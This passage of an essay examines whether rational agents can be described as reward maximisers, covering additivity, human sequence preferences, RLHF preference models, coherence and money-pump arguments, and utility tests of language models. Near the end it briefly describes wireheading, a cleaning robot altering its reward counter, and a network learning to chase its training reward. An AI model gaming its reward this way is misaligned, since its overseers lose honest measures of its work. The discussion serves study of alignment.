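Goods that are harder to pool than money offer a better check. Andersen and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt, in which 18 people chose between gambles over petrol and minced beef. All but two preferred a gamble on getting one or the other to a gamble on getting both or neither. *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2018) reports correlation aversion for gains in longevity and wealth, but correlation seeking for losses. Neither experiment involved a sequence, but they suggest that correlation aversion isn't only about money, and that whether people avoid or seek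 correlation depends on whether they see the outcomes as gains or losses.

Another possible explanation is attention. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) presents a model in which a person's attention shifts between dates according to what happens on them. The model can produce either correlation aversion or correlation seeking, depending on one parameter. If attention is the cause, people may be giving more weight to the more noticeable payments, and a clearer presentation might change their choices. Rohde and Yu tried two presentations, one listing each date's chances separately and one listing whole sequences, and found no reliable difference in correlation aversion.

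### Dinners, visits and cold water

People's judgements about sequences without risk violate additivity in a way that discounting doesn't explain. These judgements can't violate independence, because there are no lotteries to mix.

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students who preferred French dinners to Greek ones whether they would rather have a French dinner in one month or in two. Eighty per cent chose one month. The students were then offered both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, and 57 per cent wanted the Greek dinner first, so at least 37 per cent gave both answers. A discounted sum can't produce this combination. If the earlier date has more weight, the French dinner should go there in both questions. If the dates have equal weight, as unit discounting requires, the students should be indifferent in both.

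Another example changes only an event that both options share:

| | This weekend | Next weekend | Two weekends from now | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 84% |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 54% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 46% |

The last weekend is the same within each pair, so it cancels in any weighted sum, and anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. Loewenstein and Prelec attribute the reversal to a wish to spread good things out. Someone with this wish puts the French dinner on the second weekend when it is the only treat, but on the first when lobster is coming on the third.

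The order of events matters less to people when the events are further apart in time. When Loewenstein and Prelec asked museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt and one with friends, 90 per cent wanted to see the aunt first if the visits were a week apart. Only 52 per cent did if the visits were 26 weeks apart, starting this weekend. When both visits were about half a year away but again a week apart, 83 per cent wanted to see her first. People seem to care about the order when they see the two visits as one sequence. Adding up the values of individual events may approximate people's preferences better when they regard the events as unconnected.

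In these experiments, fairly small groups answered hypothetical questions, and the results depend on the method. Shane Frederick and Loewenstein found in *Conflicting Motives in Evaluations of Sequences* (2008) that different ways of asking brought out different motives, so the same people could favour improvement in one task and an even spread in another. That makes it hard to replace the sum with any single formula, but it doesn't make the sum fit people's preferences any better.

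Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used real discomfort in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, 32 men each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials. When the men chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

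If each second at 14°C causes 1 unit of discomfort and each of the 30 extra seconds causes 0.8, the total is 60 for the short trial and 84 for the long one. If discomfort is additive, the men should choose the short trial whenever the extra seconds are at all uncomfortable. The additivity axiom itself is harder to refute, because it allows the warming water to have a positive reward, as long as the men would also choose those 30 seconds over taking their hand out. Nobody asked them whether they would, though it seems unlikely that most would.

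A more serious limitation is that the men chose between their memories of the trials. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that they would surely have chosen the short trial if he had asked whether they wanted the whole long immersion or only its first part. On that view, they preferred less discomfort but misjudged which trial offered it. In the dinner examples, by contrast, respondents could see the whole sequence when they chose.

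Later studies support the effect of a milder ending on memory. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to an ordinary procedure or one with a less painful extra period at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure rated the unpleasantness of the whole experience at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. In 2022 Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 estimates from earlier research. The peak and the end together correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall ratings, while duration had almost no correlation with them. But average intensity predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

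Ratings are weaker evidence than choices of whether people care how long an experience lasts. Someone asked how unpleasant a procedure was may naturally describe its typical intensity, which needn't rise with duration, just as a two-hour drive isn't twice as fast as a one-hour drive. Ariely and Loewenstein argued in 2000 that whether duration matters depends on the question. A person can ignore duration when rating a procedure and still pay to shorten the next appointment.

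### Comparing clips to train a reward model

Programmers who train agents on human judgements usually assume additivity from the start. Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the standard method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network then learns a reward r for each step, on the assumption that

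P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips. If the sums are equal, each clip has a half chance. If the first is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues used no discount factor within a clip, and noted that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen in it.

The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This shows that a sum can be a useful approximation over a second or two. It is a weak test of the axiom, because the goal only had to fit the comparisons well enough for the robot to learn the task.

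The data also contain no lotteries, so they can't be used to tell an additive agent from one with exponential utility. The formula measures strength of preference by how consistently people choose, but consistency depends on more than strength. If two clips are identical except that the robot ends up a centimetre closer to the door in one, almost everyone may choose that one, even though the improvement is trivial. The learned scores therefore needn't be vNM utilities.

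Comparing clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward. That constant matters if the agent later controls how long an episode lasts, as the robot in the maze did.

In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues suggested that people judge a clip of behaviour by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best available behaviour, rather than by its summed reward. To test this, they recruited participants online, who learned the rewards in a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. Regret predicted the participants' answers better than summed reward did.

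Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and delivering a parcel has a reward of 50. Two clips each show a van that starts five moves from its destination. One van drives three moves towards it, and the other drives three moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the standard formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. But most people would pick the first clip, where the van has lost no reward compared with taking the best route. The second van is now eight moves away and has lost 6.

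It would be wrong to count this as evidence against additivity. When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the negative of a clip's regret is

R + V(end) − V(start),

where V is the most reward that an agent can still collect from a state. The change in V over a clip is the sum of its changes over the single steps. So regret is itself a plain sum, with a different reward for each step: 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away. Both accounts satisfy additivity, and the experiment compares two sets of numbers that people might be adding up.

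The difference still matters in practice. A later paper by Knox and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), shows that if people judge by regret but the programmer assumes summed reward, the network learns these step-by-step losses. The losses identify the best actions in the environment where people watched the clips. But V depends on that environment, so if a road closes, the learned losses may penalise what is now the best route.

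Other researchers have modeled preferences without assuming a sum of Markov rewards. Changyeon Kim and colleagues (2023) designed *Preference Transformer*, in which the reward for a step can depend on everything earlier in the clip. Each reward is weighted, and the weight depends on the whole clip. They trained the model on people's comparisons of clips of simulated robots, and agents trained on its rewards generally outperformed agents trained on Markov rewards.

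That improvement has several possible causes. People's judgements may really depend on the past, the recorded state may omit something people can see, or the larger network may be easier to learn from. Comparing the agents' final performance doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A better test would use two beginnings and two endings. A robot fetches a cup or stands still, then pours coffee or stands still. Viewers compare clips that differ only in their beginning. If the formula is right and the rewards depend only on what the robot does in each step, the odds of preferring the clip with the cup are the same for both endings. Viewers would presumably care much more about the cup if the robot then pours coffee. Recording the cup's position in the state would make pouring into a cup and pouring onto the floor different transitions, and a sum of rewards could then fit the viewers'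 preferences. If the ending still changed the odds when both beginnings led to the same recorded state, the reward would have to depend on the past.

People's answers also change with the instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions: showing participants the totals or regrets, training them to use one of these measures, and rewording the question. All three brought answers closer to the intended formula. Such interventions can help researchers collect data that suit an additive model, but a good fit may then reflect the instructions more than the participants' own way of judging.

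### Testing a norm and testing a model

If additivity is a modelling assumption, violations matter in proportion to the mistakes they cause. An additive model that misses a 6 per cent difference between two gambles may be adequate for choosing a savings plan, and one that works for two-second clips may fail for a day's work. A useful test compares how well the additive model and a model that allows dependence on the past predict new choices of the kind the additive model will be used to predict. The test should also allow for how often people contradict themselves.

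If additivity is meant as a norm, frequent violations can't refute it, just as people's arithmetic mistakes don't show that arithmetic is wrong. The relevant evidence is whether people still want to violate the axiom once they understand it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used a design of this kind in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which axioms of choice, including independence, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then made choices that could conflict with those axioms, and finally had a chance to revise. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms.

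The closest evidence about sequences suggests that additivity would do less well. Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman (1991) asked visitors to a Chicago museum to choose between jobs with the same total pay. Most wanted rising wages, although falling wages would have let them invest the difference and have more in every later year. They could have been thinking of self-control or the pleasure of getting a raise, and an additive agent can value a raise if its state records last year's wage. But most still chose rising wages after reading arguments on both sides, whereas the men in the cold-water experiment were never given arguments against their choice.

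## Can rational agents be described as reward maximisers?

Whether a rational agent is a reward maximiser depends on what we mean by the term. There are three possible claims:

- About behaviour: some reward function makes the agent's behaviour optimal.
- About preferences: some reward function ranks all lotteries over histories as the agent does.
- About mechanism: the agent works out how much reward each option would bring and chooses on that basis.

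The additivity theorem is about an agent's preferences, not its behaviour or internal mechanism. Almost anything can be described as behaving as if it maximises some reward, and an agent can satisfy every axiom without having an internal process that maximises reward.

### A reward for any behaviour

Suppose a robot follows a fixed rule that prescribes one action in each state. For any such rule, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a reward of +1 when the robot takes the prescribed action and −1 when it takes any other. A robot whose rule is to spin in the hall and bump into the fridge in the kitchen therefore earns the maximum reward at every step.

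This reward needs a small correction if the robot can affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the rule is to walk to the exit. The robot is one step away, but it could take a slide back to a point ten steps from the exit. Leaving now earns 1. Taking the slide earns −1 and the ten steps back earn 10, for a total of 9, so the rule isn't optimal. We can fix this by giving a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other action, because following the rule then earns a total of 0 and any departure from it earns less.

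A reward that fits the behaviour can still misrepresent the preferences behind it. The owner of the staircase light wants the robot to flip exactly one of two switches, and no sum of rewards can represent this goal. The corrected reward makes it optimal to flip the first switch and leave the second, with a total of 0. The owner likes flipping only the second switch just as much, but that gets −2, which is lower than the −1 for flipping both switches or neither.

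### Matching only the best policy

Pitis gives a less artificial construction. Let U*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from state s, and let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. For any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Moving the last term to the other side gives U*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], which is the equation that optimal values satisfy in a model with discount factor γ. The model therefore has the same best policy as the agent, with the same utility. Pitis calls it the optimizing decision process and proves that there is exactly one such reward function for each γ.

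The choice of γ makes no difference to the best policy. With γ = 0, future rewards don't count, but the reward for each action already includes the value of everything that can follow it. If all we know about an agent is that it acts optimally, we can't tell how it discounts.

The model's evaluation of suboptimal policies can differ from the agent's. Let the loss from taking action a in state s be U*(s) − U*(s, a), the utility the agent gives up by taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Applying Pitis's formula repeatedly shows that a policy's utility is the best utility minus the expected sum of its losses, with each loss multiplied by the agent's factors Γ from all earlier steps. The model instead multiplies each loss by a power of γ.

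This explains the reversal in the cliff example. Staying on the high path for one step lowers the best available utility from 70 to 60, and staying on the middle path lowers it from 80 to 70, a loss of 10 per step in both cases.

| Walk | Best utility from the start | Total loss for the agent | Agent's utility | Total loss in the model, γ = 0.9 | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for ever | 70 | 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 |
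| Middle for ever | 80 | 10/(1 − 0.875) = 80 | 0 | 100 | −20 |

The optimal policy has no losses, so the weights don't matter there. Pitis finds that policies closer to the model's best value tend to be better for the agent, but the model can still rank two poor policies in the wrong order.

Pitis leaves out γ = 1, but the same algebra works for tasks that are certain to end, if we give the end a utility of zero. An agent that violates additivity can therefore have a best policy that also maximises an undiscounted sum of rewards.

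This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Pitis proved that if an agent satisfies his axioms and acts optimally, some reward function explains its behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function may still capture the agent's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and additivity.

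### Does every agent maximise some utility?

Rohin Shah applied a similar construction to an argument about AI in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people infer that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals that could be dangerous if they were even slightly wrong.

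Shah objects to the last step. Every policy maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 each time the agent does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. This is true even for a robot that twitches constantly, or an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Neither has goals in the ordinary sense, so we can't infer that an agent has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

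The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. Shah points out that the construction uses only the agent's actions, in a world where we know what each action leads to. Without probabilities, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and we can always put the history the agent chose at the top. They require much more of a ranking of lotteries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, reply that the claim about behaviour also has content once we specify what the utility may depend on. In their setting, actions have deterministic results and only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can move from any room to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If it cares only about where it ends up, staying in the kitchen implies that the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, and staying in the hall implies the reverse. The same holds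 for every pair of rooms, so all rooms must be equally good. More generally, a policy is optimal only for uniform values exactly when a chain of such inconsistent choices connects all the final states.

The robot could still have a reason to stay put, such as disliking movement. Wentworth and Lorell accept that every policy is optimal for some rewards if earlier steps can have rewards too. Requiring additivity wouldn't change this, because the corrected reward of 0 and −1 is already a plain sum. Their result needs an assumption closer to path-obliviousness, which means that only the starting and final states matter.

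Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, raises a different objection, that behaviour can look coherent when the preferences producing it are not. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership without morning access. An observer could suppose the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it only wants a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently between choices, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

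Grace thinks such pressures make goal-directed behaviour more likely, though she doesn't claim to know how strong they are. Her argument depends on the preferences an agent actually has. The additivity theorem is also about these preferences, and the axiom's predictions about them can be false.

### What additivity predicts

Suppose an agent likes both coffee and cake, and its break-even probabilities for them, measured as in the first section, are p and q. Then u(a) = p × u(ab) and u(b) = q × u(ab). If the agent is additive, u(ab) = u(a) + u(b), and therefore

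p + q = 1.

The agent with utilities 2, 5 and 10 has break-even probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, so no reward function represents its preferences. The agent with utilities 4, 6 and 10 satisfies additivity, because its break-even probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1. Expected utility theory alone allows any two probabilities here. Once we know the rewards for coffee and cake, additivity also predicts every choice between lotteries over longer histories, and any of these predictions could be wrong.

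The counterexamples showed that these predictions no longer follow if the state may record the whole past, so we must first settle how to describe the steps.

### Can anyone exploit an agent that isn't additive?

A common defence of the vNM axioms is that someone could exploit an agent that violates them, using what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to cake, cake to tea and tea to coffee, and starts with tea. It will pay a cent to exchange the tea for cake, another to exchange the cake for coffee, and a third to exchange the coffee for tea. It then has tea again, but three cents less.

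A similar argument supports independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers ½B + ½C to ½A + ½C. It holds a ticket that pays A on heads and C on tails, and pays a small fee to replace A with B. If the coin lands heads, it pays again to change B back to A. Either way, it would have done better to keep the original ticket. An agent can avoid this loss by planning ahead and sticking to its plan, so the argument works only if there is some reason why the agent would reconsider after the toss.

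Neither method works against an agent that maximises expected utility over whole histories, whatever its utility function is. The agent pays for a trade only if the resulting lottery has higher expected utility even after the fee, so a series of such trades can't bring it back to its starting point with less money. New information doesn't help the trader either, because choosing the best continuation after each possible result also maximises expected utility in advance. The agent therefore has no reason to pay to reverse its plan.

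The agent with utilities 2, 5 and 10 violates additivity but satisfies all four vNM axioms, so this reasoning applies to it. It will pay more for cake after coffee than before, which is consistent because it is buying a different history each time. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

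An agent can still lose money if it makes each choice without considering the others. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Most people chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases.

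This comes closer to an argument for additivity, because an additive agent can optimise separate parts of a history independently. But it doesn't show that a rational agent must be additive. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that people who make choices separately can end up with a dominated combination unless their attitude to risk is the same at every level of wealth. Utility that is exponential or linear in money meets this condition. An agent with exponential utility can therefore safely treat independent gambles separately, although it isn't additive. An agent that violates the condition could avoid a dominated combination by considering its choices together.

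Exploitation arguments thus give an agent no reason to have additive preferences. The reasons for additivity are practical, since it lets an agent specify its preferences with fewer numbers and plan different parts of its future separately. A person or program with little memory may value these advantages highly, but an agent that does without them isn't irrational.

### Must a rational agent compare everything?

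The claim about preferences also requires completeness, which critics often consider harder to defend than the other vNM axioms. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), found it doubtful even as a standard for ideal agents. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, apply this objection to reward. They ask how we could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency, and note that some philosophers regard values such as happiness and justice as incomparable. If we specify a goal with a reward function, we have to rank them anyway. (They also say that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. This is too broad, since exponential utility satisfies independence.)

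Bowling and colleagues reply that completeness allows an agent to be indifferent, but they acknowledge that indifference isn't the same as having no preference. A small improvement can reveal the difference, as with the unranked endless policies. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the walk if it had an extra pleasant minute, while someone who finds them incomparable may still prefer neither. Treating every undecided case as indifference would therefore misrepresent some people.

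Money pumps are less effective against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. Suppose an agent can't compare a walk with either a large breakfast or a slightly smaller one. It might trade the large breakfast for the walk, then the walk for the smaller breakfast, and end up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Elliott Thornley defends a policy of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent must satisfy the vNM axioms to avoid dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, for example, constrain only an agent's degrees of belief.

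Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down, even if its preferences don't depend on the past. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to avoid relying on memory.

Additivity itself doesn't need completeness. Suppose we represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, so that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when every function gives A at least as much utility as B. (This is possible under suitable continuity conditions.) Indifference then means that A and B have equal utility under every function. The earlier proof begins with two descriptions of the same lottery and uses additivity to derive an indifference. We can apply its result to each function separately:

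uᵢ(t·h) = rᵢ(t) + uᵢ(h).

Each transition now has several rewards, all with weight one. For example, the walk might have rewards of 3 for health and 1 for pleasure, while the breakfast has 1 and 3. The agent can't compare the two activities. Adding 0.5 to both of the walk's rewards gives 3.5 and 1.5, which still doesn't make it comparable to the breakfast, so the agent lacks a single reward for each transition.

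### Whose preferences does the reward represent?

Whether completeness is reasonable also depends on who holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, which belong to the agent, from objective goals, which belong to a designer who wants the agent to achieve something. A designer's preferences concern histories of what the *designer* observes, which may include the agent's actions and facts that the agent can't see.

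For example, the staircase robot may not know whether the light is on, while its owner does. The owner can give the robot a reward of 1 at the end if the light is on and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov in the owner's description of events because it depends only on the last observation, but in the robot's description it depends on what the robot did at the first switch. The same goal can therefore satisfy the axioms for the owner and violate them for the robot. A robot with no record of its first action may also be unable to learn the right behaviour, even though the reward expresses the goal correctly.

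Bowling and colleagues answer the psychological evidence of human inconsistency by distinguishing between stating a goal and acting on it. A programmer may make inconsistent choices at lunch and still specify a consistent goal for a taxi. This is a reasonable defence of the axioms as conditions on specifications, but it assumes that the programmer can rank every outcome that might matter.

A designer who can't do so but has several rewards for each transition, as in the walk-and-breakfast example, can give the agent a weighted sum of them with positive weights. Whenever the designer strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function and a higher one under at least one, so its weighted sum is higher too. The agent's ranking therefore never contradicts the designer's and only adds comparisons that the designer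 hasn't made. With equal weights, the walk and the breakfast both get a reward of 4, and the improved walk gets 5, so the agent prefers it to the breakfast.

Incompleteness therefore doesn't prevent a designer from using rewards. But the rewards don't distinguish comparisons that express the designer's judgement from arbitrary ones. The agent will give up a breakfast for the improved walk as readily as it makes any other choice, even though the designer might have wanted it to ask first.

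### Reward as a description and as a training signal

The reward in the theorem only describes preferences. In reinforcement learning, "reward" also means a number that a program produces during training and uses to change the agent.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. On their view, an agent that learns to gain reward in a rich environment would have to develop abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. Bowling and colleagues treat this as separate from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express goals. Both hypotheses could be true of an agent that never thinks about reward.

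Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect trained agents to want reward by default. His argument rests on how training works. Suppose an agent has a single adjustable number θ and chooses coffee with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0, this is one half. The agent happens to choose coffee and gets a reward of 2. A simple learning rule with a step size of 0.1 changes θ by

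0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

The agent now chooses coffee with probability of about 0.525. The reward determined the size and direction of the change, but the agent has no record of that reward and doesn't predict future ones. If the training program stops producing rewards, the agent keeps choosing coffee at the same rate.

Other agents do calculate rewards. A planning program may predict the results of each sequence of actions, add up the rewards, and carry out the sequence with the highest total. The claim about mechanism is true of such a program. A large neural network could also learn to predict its training reward and act to increase it, so Turner's argument doesn't settle what any particular network does. To find out, we would have to examine the network, or test it where gaining reward and doing the intended task require different actions.

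Even an agent that calculates rewards may be maximising either the reward reading or what the reading is meant to measure. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point per clean room and could alter its counter to show a million. A robot that maximises the reading will alter the counter, while one that evaluates the change by its current standard, clean rooms, gains nothing by doing so. Shah discusses this problem, known as wireheading, and credits the philosopher Daniel Dewey with the solution of having the system evaluate such changes before making them. Both kinds of robot can have additive preferences, one adding up readings and the other clean rooms, so the theorem doesn't support one over the other.

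So training an agent on an undiscounted sum of rewards doesn't guarantee that its preferences are additive. Training affects what the agent does in the situations it meets, and we have seen that very different rankings of lotteries can share the same best policy.

### Testing the preferences of language models

Researchers can test a language model's preferences without knowing how it works, by asking it to choose between described outcomes. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and colleagues gave an OpenAI model budgets to divide between alternatives. Some tasks involved risk and others payments at different dates. The model's choices were largely consistent with maximising some utility function, more so than people's choices in the same tasks.

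Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied a wider range of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence or so, and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer preference cycles, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of the lotteries' outcomes. This is evidence that the vNM axioms approximately describe the stated preferences of the more capable models of that time.

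The evidence is weaker for completeness than for transitivity. A model that must choose one of two options has no way to report that it can't compare them, and a confident answer may reflect the wording of the question. The test with small improvements would be more informative. If a model regularly fails to choose between A and B, and also between B and a slightly better version of A, its preferences may be incomplete.

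Mazeika and colleagues also found that hyperbolic discounting fitted GPT-4o's choices between sooner and later payments well. Each option was a single payment, so these choices can't show whether the value of one event depends on another. They could show whether waiting lowers utility by the same amount before a small payment as before a large one, as additivity requires.

A direct test of additivity needs a question that involves both risk and sequences. The earlier choice between getting coffee and cake together or apart would work, and so would the budgets that Lanier and colleagues gave to students.

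The results would still depend on how we presented the histories. A model that reads "you finish one project and then another" is judging a description of two events, whereas an agent that has just finished the first project has it in its own history. To find out whether a reward function describes the agent's preferences while it works, we should therefore repeat the test partway through a task. If the model's written answers satisfied additivity but it valued the second project differently after completing the first, a reward fitted to those answers would mispredict what it does next.
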